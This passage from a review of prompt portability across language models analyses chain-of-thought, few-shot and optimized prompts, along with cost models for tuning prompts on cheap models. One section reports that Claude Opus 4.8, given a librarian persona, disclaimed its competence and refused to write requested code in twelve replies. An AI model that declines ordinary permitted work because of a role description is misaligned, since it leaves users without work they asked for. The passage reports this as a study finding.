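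This explanation predates the newer models in the replication. In *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) added "Let's think step-by-step" to arithmetic problems. On one set, this raised GPT-3's score from 17.7% to 78.7%. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, already wrote out its steps unprompted, and on that set it scored 91.8% without the sentence and 96.0% with it. On four of the six arithmetic sets, the sentence lowered ChatGPT's score. This fits the replication, where chain of thought did not help GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 already worked step by step without being asked, comparing it with GPT-4o starts too late to show the prompt losing its benefit.

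The step-by-step instruction still helped ChatGPT on some other tasks, though. It raised accuracy from 2.6% to 70.4% on joining the last letters of several words, and from 27.7% to 58.9% on tracking objects that people swap. Chen, Chen and colleagues propose that ChatGPT's training included arithmetic problems paired with the instruction, but they couldn't inspect the training data.

Stronger evidence comes from comparing models of similar size with different training. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, the school maths problems that Khan used. The step-by-step sentence added 2.3 points on both Qwen2.5-7B and Mathstral, which Mistral trained specially for mathematics, but 14.1 on Llama-3.1-8B, a general model. Llama also had the largest share of its errors removed,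 at 43%, compared with 20% for Qwen and 14% for Mathstral. All three models date from 2024, so a rule based on release date would not have predicted the difference.

Reasoning models fit the explanation too. In *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini summarized code in one sentence, and another language model rated the summaries from 1 to 5. Asking GPT-4o to criticize and correct its own summary raised its score on Python code from 3.71 to 4.46. The same request lowered o1-mini's score from 4.12 to 3.71.

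Absorption still can't be a general law. If it were, gains would shrink from one generation to the next, but two of them grew in the Qwen pair. A newer model may be better at using examples, just as only the largest models of 2022 could use worked reasoning. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) reports another counterexample. At one of the harder levels of a spatial-reasoning test, a reasoning prompt raised the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent model, from 10.2% to 42.7%. The same prompt lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B at the harder levels. Formatting was part of the problem at the hardest level, where most models produced far less valid output in the required format after writing out their reasoning.

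### Does added information last longer?

Input-output examples show the model how a function should behave in cases that the description leaves open, whereas chain of thought adds no information about the function. In the nanoseconds task, one example shows that the output should be "01:15:23" when the caller supplies no time zone. That format is an arbitrary choice, so no amount of training would let a model work it out. Khojah and colleagues read through 40 failed functions and found that examples had helped mostly by supplying missing edge cases and formats.

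This distinction fits the results for all three newer models in the replication. Few-shot and contrastive prompts, which contain examples of the function's behaviour, raised their scores, while chain of thought and program of thought, which contain none, lowered them. The distinction fits the older models less well. Mistral-7B improved with all four techniques, and Qwen2 did worse with both few-shot and contrastive prompts. The pattern is also easy to see in hindsight, and all the results come from the same 195 functions.

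The wrong explanations in the contrastive prompt probably add little information, since a program made them by shuffling the correct ones. On Mistral-Large, the contrastive prompt did about as well as plain few-shot examples (89.0 functions against 88.7). It did better by about five functions on GPT-4o and by three on Qwen2.5. Rudyk and colleagues didn't test the correct explanations without the wrong ones, so the source of those gains is unclear.

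Wang, Sun and colleagues found a much larger effect of missing information when they asked the two models to translate code from Python to Java. Without an example, GPT-4o scored 0 and o1-mini 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, largely because the models wrote a whole Java class where the tests expected a single function. One example of the expected format raised the scores to 0.776 and 0.803. For translation from Java to Python, the format was not a problem, and an example changed either score by about 0.01 at most.

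Wang, Sun and colleagues also tested AgentCoder, a system in which models write code and tests, run them, and revise the code after failures. On HumanEval's short programming problems, it raised GPT-4o's score from 90.4% to 96.3%, while chain of thought raised it only to 91.5%. Without the test results and revisions, AgentCoder scored 87.8%, below the plain prompt. They conclude that feedback from running the code matters more than the wording of the prompts. But their comparison also removed the extra attempts, so some of the gain may come from trying again.

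Extra information doesn't always help, even when it is relevant. Khojah and colleagues gave models lists of packages they could use, but this brought no significant gain. When a package was unfamiliar, the model sometimes imported functions from it that didn't exist. Extra information can also be wrong. UniTrans, a translation system that relies on tests written by the model itself, lowered o1-mini's Python-to-Java score from 0.803 to 0.682, and the researchers found that some of those tests misrepresented the original program.

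In Pushkin and colleagues' maths study, worked examples from the GSM8K training set lowered Mathstral's score from 83.8% to at most 74.2%, and Qwen2.5 also did worse with them. These results are compatible with the idea that examples still help newer models, because the code studies use a different kind of few-shot example. Their examples describe the function that the model must write, while the maths examples are solutions to other problems. The maths examples add nothing to a question that is already complete, and they push the model towards someone else's style of working. When Pushkin and colleagues replaced them with solutions that Mathstral had written itself, nearly all of the loss disappeared.

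So a gain is more likely to last if the prompt supplies correct facts about the task that the model can't infer. The absence of such facts is a less reliable sign that a gain will disappear, since the step-by-step sentence still added 14 points on Llama-3.1.

### A librarian persona on two flagship models

Prompts can also fail when moved between models of similar rank. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then the flagships of Anthropic and OpenAI, on 12 coding tasks. Each model did every task five times under each of four system prompts, which are instructions given before the user's request. One prompt had no persona, two described software engineers, and one described Linnea, a research librarian. The librarian prompt was meant as a control of equal length that didn't mention programming. It didn't tell the model to refuse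 or to avoid code, and every task asked for a complete code block.

| System prompt | Opus 4.8, share of tests passed | GPT-5.5, share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Thorough engineer | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Minimalist engineer | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Research librarian | 0.67 | 0.95 |

In 55 of its 60 replies as the librarian, Opus included a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer". Twelve replies contained no code and scored zero. The other 48 averaged about 0.84, so most of the drop in its average score from 0.92 to 0.67 came from Opus declining to write code rather than writing worse code. GPT-5.5 gave no disclaimers and never refused.

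Salomon and colleagues planned in advance to test whether personas affect the two models differently, but they defined and counted the disclaimers and refusals only after seeing them. The size of the loss is also uncertain because there were only 12 tasks. The planned analysis found a very clear difference between the models in how personas affected correctness (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁸), but it assumed that a persona has the same effect on every task. When the researchers allowed the effect to vary between tasks, p rose to 0.116. The change in behaviour is harder to attribute to chance, since disclaimers appeared in most of Opus's replies on all 12 tasks.

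Neither engineer persona improved correctness on either model, though baselines of 0.92 and 0.97 left little room for improvement. Absorption doesn't explain the librarian result, because there was no useful technique to absorb. One model treated the description as a part to play, and the other treated it as background. Someone moving the prompt from GPT-5.5 to Opus could not have predicted this difference from the models' price, generation or baseline score.

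## Optimized prompts that lose accuracy on another model

The librarian prompt failed on Opus even though nobody had tuned it to GPT-5.5. An optimizer fits a prompt much more closely to one model, because it keeps only the wording that raises that model's score. Some of that wording may be useless or harmful with another model.

Wang and colleagues call this problem "model drifting". They tuned a prompt on each of several models and ran it on the others. Three of their comparisons, including the switch from GPT-4o to o3 mentioned earlier, used the 164 problems of HumanEval:

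| Source → target | Moved prompt | Target's own prompt | Transfer gap | Gap in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 → Llama-3.1-70B | 68.70 | 79.47 | −10.77 | about 18 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 92.27 | 98.37 | −6.10 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B → GPT-5 | 96.95 | 99.39 | −2.44 | 4 |

These gaps can't be positive by definition, so only their size is informative. The gap on GPT-5 is small and could easily be chance, since GPT-5 failed an average of one problem with its own prompt and five with Llama's over three runs. The other two gaps are 2.2 and 2.6 standard errors from zero if the two sets of answers are independent, so they are probably real.

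The target model's own prompt also has an advantage in this comparison. The optimizer tuned it on 50 questions, apparently from HumanEval itself, which would be nearly a third of the test. The optimizer tuned the transferred prompts the same way, but to fix a different model's mistakes.

The search can also miss better prompts. On CodeContests, a set of harder programming problems, o4-mini scored 47.88% with the prompt tuned on it and 58.79% with a prompt that Wang and colleagues had adapted from the one tuned on GPT-4o. Because the search can miss a prompt that scores about 11 points higher, small transfer gaps measured this way are unreliable.

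### Did the moved prompts beat the baseline?

On HumanEval, Llama-3.1-70B scored 68.7% with both the default prompt and the prompt optimized for GPT-5. With the prompt optimized for Llama itself, it scored 10.8 points higher than with either.

GPT-4o's prompt also scored 68.70% on Llama, and three identical scores are a strange coincidence. The optimizer's design may explain them, because it starts from an existing prompt and rewrites it only after the model fails a calibration question. GPT-5 fails hardly any HumanEval problems, so its "tuned" prompt may be the default prompt with few or no changes.

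The o3 comparison has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues say that the GPT-4o prompt behind the 92.27% "can also be viewed as a default prompt". If so, 92.27% is o3's baseline score, and the six-point difference is its gain from tuning. A firm that kept this prompt after switching to o3 would miss that gain, but the prompt wouldn't lower o3's accuracy. Llama's prompt on GPT-5 would then be the only one of the three that tuning had clearly changed, and GPT-5 solved four fewer problems with it.

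For two agent benchmarks, Wang and colleagues report the default prompt separately. SWE-Bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues to fix. TravelPlanner has 180 requests for trips that must meet a list of constraints, and the model either receives the travel information or has to look it up first. The scores are percentages of issues fixed or of plans that met every constraint:

| Benchmark | Source → target | Default prompt | Moved prompt | After PromptBridge |
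|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | o4-mini → o3 | 32.0 | 33.4 | 46.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | o4-mini → Llama-3.1-70B | 6.6 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| TravelPlanner, information given | GPT-4o → o3 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 7.22 |
| TravelPlanner, information given | GPT-4o → Llama-3.1-70B | 0.56 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| TravelPlanner, with research | GPT-4o → o3 | 1.67 | 0.56 | 2.22 |

Four of the five moved prompts beat the default, but only slightly. Two prompts fixed more software issues than the default, by seven and five. Of the three tested on trips, two beat the default by three and two trips, and one fell short by two. On o4-mini, the SWE-Bench prompt had fixed 18 more issues than the default. On a third benchmark, Terminal-Bench, GPT-4o's tuned prompt did no better than the default on o3. Most of the moved prompts in this study therefore performed about as well as the default.

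### Rewriting a prompt for its new model

PromptBridge is Wang and colleagues' method for adapting a prompt to a new model without tuning it again for each task. It works in three steps:

1. On each of 54 programming tasks with known answers, an optimizer tunes one prompt for the source model and one for the target, with GPT-5 as the reflector model. A prompt's score depends mostly on how closely the answers resemble the reference answers, and partly on whether the code is well formed.
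2. GPT-5 reads the pairs of prompts and summarizes how the target's prompts typically differ from the source's.
3. For a new task, GPT-5 receives the source model's prompt and this summary, and writes a version for the target. This step needs no questions from the new task.

The prompt it wrote for o3 asks for Python code with no explanation, the exact function names that the problem requires, type hints, and careful handling of cases such as empty inputs. Most programmers would give this advice to any model. The settings allow up to 20 × 20 × 10 = 4,000 rewrites per task and model in the first step, but a firm only has to do that step once for each pair of models.

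On SWE-Bench, the rewritten prompt raised o3's score from 33.4% to 46.0%, or 63 more issues fixed. Wang and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 27.39%, but their own formula gives 37.7%, because they divided the 12.6-point increase by the new score instead of the old one. Llama's score rose from 7.6% to 8.8%, which is a relative gain of 15.79% but only six more issues fixed.

Terminal-Bench has only 80 tasks, which an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. Wang and colleagues report relative gains of 39.44% on o3 and 10.53% on o4-mini over the prompt moved from GPT-4o. o3 solved 36.25% of the tasks with the default prompt and no more with the moved prompt. By the stated formula, its 39.44% gain is therefore at most about 14 percentage points, or 11 tasks. In another test, they adapted the default prompt from o3 to GPT-4o and report a 25% gain. GPT-4o scored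 15% with the default prompt, so it solved 15 tasks instead of 12.

GPT-5 does the rewriting, so the improvement might come from having a strong model edit the prompt, and not from the comparison of prompts in the first two steps. Wang and colleagues tested this by also asking GPT-5 to improve the prompt for a named target model with no other information. Averaged over five programming benchmarks, the scores were:

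| Target | GPT-4o's prompt | Plain GPT-5 rewrite | PromptBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 69.0 |
| o4-mini | 65.1 | 67.8 | 70.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.2 | 40.6 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.1 | 44.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.6 | 38.9 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.5 | 30.2 | 29.8 |

For the two Llama models, the plain rewrite provided most or all of the improvement. For o3, only PromptBridge helped, and about three quarters of its lead over the plain rewrite came from CodeContests, where PromptBridge scored 56.36% and the plain rewrite 31.88%. The results also depend heavily on which model does the rewriting. When Qwen3-32B did both the summarizing and the rewriting, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51.22% on HumanEval, compared with 68.70% using GPT-4o's unchanged prompt.

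The repair made less difference in MapCoder, a system in which four agents recall similar problems, plan, write code and debug it. With Llama-3.1-70B in all four roles, the original handwritten prompts scored 87.59% on HumanEval and the rewritten ones 87.80%. When Llama was used only for planning, the rewritten prompt scored 87.20%, lower than the original's 92.07%. There may have been little to repair because a debugging agent can catch some of the errors that a badly matched prompt causes.

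Changing the task can hurt accuracy more than changing the model. Wang and colleagues also ran GEPA on the calibration data and tested the resulting prompt on HumanEval, where Llama-3.1-70B scored 35.98%, about half its score with GPT-4o's prompt. They attribute the low score to overfitting to the training tasks.

### Telling a cautious model to be cautious

The largest clear loss comes from a grammar-correction study, Karpo and Chernodub's *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), in which models were meant to fix real errors in learners' essays and change nothing else. The starting prompt had 25 error types and eight worked examples. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, with some human guidance, then tuned the prompt separately for four models. It tried about a hundred prompts per model, making one change at a time and keeping those that raised the score on 4,384 development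 sentences.

The score combines precision (P), the share of the model's edits that are correct, with recall (R), the share of the needed corrections that it makes. Precision counts for more, because a needless change to a learner's sentence is worse than a missed error:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

Karpo and Chernodub ran each tuned prompt on all four models. They gave the models several sentences per call, which itself makes models edit less, so a fair comparison needs the same number of sentences on both sides. The table therefore includes the starting prompt at both settings:

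| Prompt (sentences per call) | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt (5) | 50.74 | 54.29 | 57.12 | 54.97 |
| Starting prompt (15) | 48.53 | 55.80 | 57.56 | 55.23 |
| Tuned on Qwen3-8B (5) | 52.28 | 54.92 | 58.52 | 56.66 |
| Tuned on GPT-4.1-mini (15) | 42.24 | 57.40 | 58.04 | 58.17 |
| Tuned on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (15) | 45.52 | 56.97 | 59.47 | 58.22 |
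| Tuned on Gemini 3 Flash (15) | 23.64 | 54.13 | 58.36 | 59.04 |

Every model did best with its own prompt. On the three commercial models, though, eight of the nine prompts transferred from another model still beat the starting prompt at the same setting. The exception, Gemini's prompt on GPT-4.1-mini, lost 1.7 points.

Qwen3-8B did worse with all three prompts from the commercial models than with the starting prompt. With Gemini's prompt, it scored 23.64 at 15 sentences per call. Karpo and Chernodub compare this with the starting prompt's score of 50.74 at five sentences per call, a difference of about 27 points. The starting prompt scored 48.53 at 15 sentences, so the change of prompt accounts for about 25 points of the loss.

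The prompts were tuned and compared on the same sentences, which inflates each model's score with its own prompt. On a separate test from 2014, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.7 and 0.4 points lower with their own tuned prompts than with the starting prompt. But this bias can't explain Qwen's loss, because that loss is measured from the starting prompt, which wasn't tuned on Qwen.

Gemini's prompt contains the advice "When in doubt, leave the original unchanged" and warns that every unnecessary edit is a mistake. That was good advice for Gemini 3 Flash, which made the most edits of the four models under the starting prompt. Qwen made the fewest. This is how precision and recall changed when each model switched from the starting prompt to Gemini's, at 15 sentences per call:

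| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.8 → 65.5 | 53.1 → 42.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61.0 → 65.7 | 41.6 → 31.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.0 → 68.5 | 39.5 → 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8 → 61.5 | 24.8 → 6.8 |

With Gemini's prompt, all four models made fewer of the needed corrections. Gemini lost 20% of its recall, but its remaining edits became much more accurate, which made up for the loss. Qwen lost 72% of its recall, going from missing three quarters of the errors to missing 93%, and its edits became no more precise.

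Checking each model's precision and recall under the starting prompt could have revealed this risk before anyone moved the prompt. A prompt that pushes a model towards caution will probably suit other models that edit too much, and these two scores identify those models. The combined score would not have been enough, since Qwen's was only about seven points below Gemini's.

### Cutting an example down for one model

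In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) tested how much of a prompt a model needs. They used a prompt with a 1,749-character worked example that shows a model how to turn requests for Python functions into logical formulas. They shortened the example with delta debugging, a method programmers use to find the smallest input that still triggers a bug. A program deletes a piece of the example, runs the model on two test inputs, and restores the piece if the formulas no longer match those from the full example. It repeats this with other and smaller pieces until it can remove nothing more.

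They did this for six open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters. On average, 65% of the characters were unnecessary. Llama-3.3-70B needed the least text, about 29 tokens that would mean little to a human reader.

Alfageeh and colleagues then ran each shortened example on the five other models, for a total of 30 pairings. At temperature 0, eight pairings produced no usable output. The other 22 matched the full example's results 78.1% of the time on average, including eight that matched perfectly. The paper calls transfer "the common case", which is fair if transfer means getting usable output. But if the eight failures count as zero, the average falls to about 57%, on a task where the full example was supposed to make every model succeed.

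The shortest examples generally transferred worst. Llama-3.3-70B's version had 29 tokens and averaged less than 50% on other models, while Gemma 2 9B's had about 90 tokens and averaged 96.7%. Qwen-2.5-32B's version had about 63 tokens and failed on all five other models. In a repeat of the procedure at a temperature of 0.5, Qwen kept about 97 tokens, and this longer version worked on all five, averaging 93.4%. The two Qwen versions differ in temperature as well as length, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length, but it suggests that the shorter one lacked something the other models needed.

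Some models did better with another model's shortened example than with their own. Qwen-2.5-72B matched the full example 90.8% of the time with its own version and 100% with three other models' versions. All of these results come from one worked example and two test inputs, so the percentages could be quite different on another task.

Making a prompt shorter doesn't always make it less portable. *No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces GRACE, an optimizer that condenses the prompt whenever its score stops improving, and reports that prompts GRACE tuned on DeepSeek-V3 transfer better than those from rival optimizers. GRACE replaces narrow details with more general guidance, whereas delta debugging deletes any text that can be removed without lowering one model's score, even if other models need it to interpret the task.

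### Many small changes on an inference test

Most studies transfer prompts between a handful of models, but Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) used eleven in *Surrogate Fidelity*, from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The task was ANLI, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. They optimized a prompt for each model with 20 steps of GEPA, then tested each prompt on the other ten models, for 110 transfers in total.

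Optimized prompts moved to another model scored 1.4% lower on average than that model's untuned baseline prompt. That is about six of the 400 questions, which could easily be chance for a single move. The average over 110 moves is more reliable, but less so than if the moves were independent, because they share questions, prompts and models.

A typical prompt moved to another model changed about 38 of 400 answers, or about 10%, for a net loss of six correct answers. The exception was the prompt tuned on Llama 4 Maverick, which changed 46% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, by far the smallest model in the study.

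Chlenski and colleagues also tested whether a new prompt pushes different models in the same direction. They gave all eleven models the same ten alternative prompts and measured how much each prompt shifted a model's preference between possible answers. The shifts in one model explained only about 9% of the variation in another model's shifts. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which gave very similar answers under any given prompt, had largely unrelated responses to a change of prompt. Two models that give similar answers can therefore need different prompts.

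### Why prompts lose accuracy

Wang and colleagues suggest that models are suited to different prompt formats. Developers train them on different text, use different tokenizers and mark the parts of a conversation with different labels. Llama 3, for instance, has a special role for tool calls that GPT models lack. This explanation is plausible for prompts that involve tools, but none of these studies changed only a prompt's format when moving it to another model.

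Karpo and Chernodub got their biggest improvement in tuning for Qwen3-8B by presenting the eight examples as a conversation between a user and an assistant instead of as a list. The resulting prompt also beat the starting prompt on the three commercial models with the same number of sentences per call, so a format that helps one model doesn't necessarily hurt others.

Of the possible reasons for the lost accuracy, missing information has the most direct evidence. Alfageeh and colleagues shortened examples by removing text that the source model didn't need, and the other models often failed without it. An ordinary optimizer could also leave out information that other models need, though the omission would be harder to notice. If the source model already writes a function to return an empty list for empty input, an instruction to do so won't raise its score, so the optimizer may drop it.

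A small model may also be unable to do what a prompt requires. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes a system that learned to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, its prompts raised accuracy from 42.5% to 47.5% on the smaller Flash-Lite and from 72.5% to 80% on the larger Pro, removing 9% of Flash-Lite's errors and 27% of Pro's. According to the paper, a model needs some reasoning ability to carry out the detailed procedures in the prompt. The results fit this explanation, but they come from one task and one model family, and the experiment didn't compare easier and harder instructions.

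Qwen's large drop on grammar correction seems to have come from following Gemini's instruction to leave sentences alone too strictly. Qwen made very few edits, and its precision hardly changed. If it had been unable to follow the prompt, it would probably have made more bad edits.

That points to the remaining explanation, that tuning fits a prompt to one model's errors. Karpo and Chernodub's prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tell the model to split sentences such as "I was tired, I went home" in two. Their Gemini prompt allows only a few punctuation fixes, not including this one, and forbids removing commas. The correct answers are the same for all the models, so these rules can't all come from the task. At least some of them compensate for what a particular model does too much or too little.

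Chlenski and colleagues give the same explanation for their ANLI result, but neither study tested it by separating the rules that describe the task from those that correct a model's habit. Gemini's grammar prompt also dropped the list of error types and replaced the eight examples with five new ones, and either change could have lowered Qwen's accuracy. Making the changes to Qwen's starting prompt one at a time would show which ones did.

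## Prompts optimized on a cheap model and used on a stronger one

In the grammar study, the prompt optimized on Qwen3-8B slightly raised the scores of all three commercial models, although their prompts lowered Qwen's score. Several other studies report gains from moving prompts from a weak model to a stronger one. Optimizing on a cheap model could save a lot of money, because running the executor accounts for most of the cost of a search.

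### From Qwen3-8B to GPT-4.1 Mini

Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to tune prompts on Qwen3-8B for six tasks, then ran the prompts unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. Qwen3-8B both executed the prompts and proposed revisions to them, so GPT-4.1 Mini played no part in the search. The tasks included HotpotQA, which asks questions that need facts from more than one document; IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about the form of its answer; HoVer, which requires searching for the documents needed to check a claim; and PUPA, which requires rewriting private queries.

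| Task | Baseline | Qwen's prompt | Own GEPA prompt | Transferred gain | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.00 | 65.67 | 69.00 | +27.67 | −3.33 |
| IFBench | 47.79 | 49.83 | 52.72 | +2.04 | −2.89 |
| HoVer | 46.33 | 54.67 | 51.67 | +8.34 | +3.00 |
| PUPA | 78.57 | 90.05 | 94.47 | +11.48 | −4.42 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.33 | 52.67 | 59.33 | +3.34 | −6.66 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.20 | 59.31 | 64.13 | +1.11 | −4.82 |
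| Average | 53.03 | 62.03 | 65.22 | +9.00 | −3.19 |

Prompts optimized on Qwen improved GPT-4.1 Mini's scores on all six tasks. Their average gain was about three quarters of the 12.19 points gained with prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini itself, which did better on five of the six tasks. Half of the Qwen prompts' total gain came from HotpotQA, and on the two mathematics tests they provided only 28% of the gain from GPT-4.1 Mini's own prompts. A version of GEPA that merges parts of different prompts raised the average gain from optimizing on GPT-4.1 Mini to 13.33 points.

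Agrawal and colleagues emphasize a different comparison, in which GEPA prompts optimized on Qwen beat prompts that two other optimizers tuned directly on GPT-4.1 Mini. MIPROv2 gained 5.64 points, and TextGrad, which revises a prompt using written criticism, gained 6.11. This comparison changes the optimizer as well as the source model, so it shows that a good optimizer run on another model can beat a worse one run on the target model. Someone who can afford to run GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini would still get better results by tuning there.

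*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) reports the same pattern for questions about images. On Qwen3.5-4B, prompts tuned on three other vision models scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than the prompt TextGrad tuned on Qwen3.5-4B itself, but 1.9 to 3.5 points lower than the prompt the paper's own optimizer tuned on it. In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026), most prompts evolved on Qwen3-8B also helped Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b.

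### How a cheap source model lowers the cost

Oved and colleagues at IBM Research used this kind of transfer to save money. One model often serves as source, reflector and target. They instead used the cheapest model available as the source, which answered the questions during the search, and a strong model as the reflector. They then ran the finished prompt on a more expensive target.

Their equation for the cost of a GEPA search is roughly

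search cost ≈ (K × N + 2 × A × b) × c(source) + A × c(reflector),

where c is the cost of one call. The reflector attempts A rewrites. The source model tries each one, along with the prompt it came from, on b examples. K of the rewrites score well enough to continue, and the source model runs each of those on all N selection examples.

If A is 40, K is 10, N is 300 and b is 3, the search makes 3,240 calls to the source model and 40 to the reflector. At 5 cents per reflector call and 2 cents per target call, searching on the target costs $66.80. Using a source model that costs a tenth of a cent per call reduces the total to $5.24. A cheaper reflector could save at most another $2.

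In Oved and colleagues' runs, more than 96% of the search tokens went to answering. The reflector made under 5% of the calls but typically took about a quarter of the cheap search's budget because its price was higher.

Tuning prompts directly on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna cost 5.6 to 14 times as much as tuning them on a cheap source model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long reasoning before each answer, direct tuning cost 25 to 54 times as much. On HotpotQA, it cost $564.50, compared with $10.50 for the cheap search. The saving is smaller for target models that are cheap to run. Direct tuning on GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, cost about two to four times as much as the cheap search. When Oved and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on shared company hardware as the source model, they spent $2 or less per search on outside models, excluding the cost of the hardware.

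The cheap HotpotQA search saved money by using fewer tokens as well as through lower prices. At Haiku's prices, the source model's tokens would have cost $33.00. Adding $1.97 for the reflector brings the total to $34.97, still less than the $40.77 spent on tuning directly on Haiku. The same was true in 15 of the 24 cases checked.

The prompt a search produces also affects the cost of every later question. On LiveBench-Math, the cheap search's prompt made Haiku write about 810 more tokens per answer than its native prompt. Those extra tokens would use up the $13.15 saved on the search after about 4,400 questions. On HotpotQA with Luna, the saving would last for about a million questions. On HoVer, the cheap search's prompts were also cheaper to use, so the saving would never run out.

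### Results on five target models

Oved and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA, IFBench, LiveBench-Math and HoVer, with eleven models and three repeats of each search. They measured each prompt's regret, which is the transfer gap with its sign reversed, and divided that gap by the native score to compare tasks. On IFBench, Luna scored 67.9 with the prompt from the cheap search and 66.6 with its own, so the regret was −1.3 and the relative advantage was 1.3 / 66.6, or about 2%.

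The table gives the transfer gap in percentage points for all 48 combinations of search, target and task:

| Source and reflector | Target | HotpotQA | IFBench | LiveBench-Math | HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano, Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-4.1 Mini | +1.2 | +0.9 | 0.0 | +3.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.9 | +7.5 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5.5 | GPT-4.1 Mini | +0.1 | −2.2 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
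| GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | +9.0 | +1.3 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.3 | −1.5 | +2.4 | −1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.4 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-4.1 Mini | +2.9 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.9 | +5.3 | +1.0 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | +4.9 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
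| Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.5 | GPT-4.1 Mini | +3.4 | −2.3 | 0.0 | +5.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.3 | +6.7 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | +3.6 | +0.8 | −0.3 | +1.0 |

In 36 of the 48 cases, the prompt optimized on the cheap model did at least as well as the one optimized on the target model. On average, it scored 2.8% higher in relative terms, or about 1.4 percentage points. The worst result was a relative loss of 6.1%, on HoVer with Haiku.

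Oved and colleagues call this "positive transfer", but the average advantage is not very robust. Half of the 48 results come from Qwen3-8B, and Qwen is the only one of the four model families whose 95% interval excludes zero. When Oved and colleagues gave less weight to the noisier results, the average fell slightly below zero.

The 48 results also share only 20 native scores, one for each target and task, so one poor native search can affect several results. Two of the native searches seem to have been poor. GEPA's native prompt for Luna scored 50.4 on HotpotQA, while MIPROv2 reached 57.1 when tuned on the same model. Haiku's native IFBench prompt scored 47.1, and a search with a better reflector raised that to 56.0. These two native scores affect six of the 48 comparisons, and those six account for more than half of the total relative advantage. The other 42 average about +1.4%.

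The evidence that these prompts beat the untuned baseline prompt is much stronger. In 47 of the 48 cases, the target scored higher with the prompt optimized on the cheap model than with the baseline. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash on IFBench, which scored 73.1 with the baseline prompt, 71.2 with the native prompt and 69.7 with the cheap model's prompt.

Some of the largest gains probably came from simple information about the task. HotpotQA counts an answer as correct only if it matches the short reference answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23.4 with the baseline prompt because, according to Oved and colleagues, it tended not to give a bare short answer. The prompt from the cheap search raised its score to 58.0. Asking for short answers would help any model with this problem, no matter which model the optimizer used to find that instruction.

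The baseline prompts were only 12 to 74 tokens long, so a person might have achieved some of these gains by hand. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) used GEPA to tune prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 for algebra and for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Handwritten chain-of-thought prompts beat GEPA's on both tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on algebra with GLM 5. The scores are all multiples of 1/36, so each test apparently had only about 36 questions. Even so, a test of transfer should include a good handwritten prompt as well as a minimal one.

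### Using the same reflector for both searches

In all 48 comparisons, the cheap search used a strong reflector, while the native search used the target model as its own reflector. The cheap search therefore had a weaker source model but usually a better writer. Oved and colleagues separated these two changes on IFBench, with Haiku as the target:

| Source model | Reflector | Haiku's score | Search cost |
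|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Haiku 4.5 | 39.5 | $1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Sonnet 5 | 54.6 | $3.11 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 | $22.17 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 | 56.0 | $28.52 |

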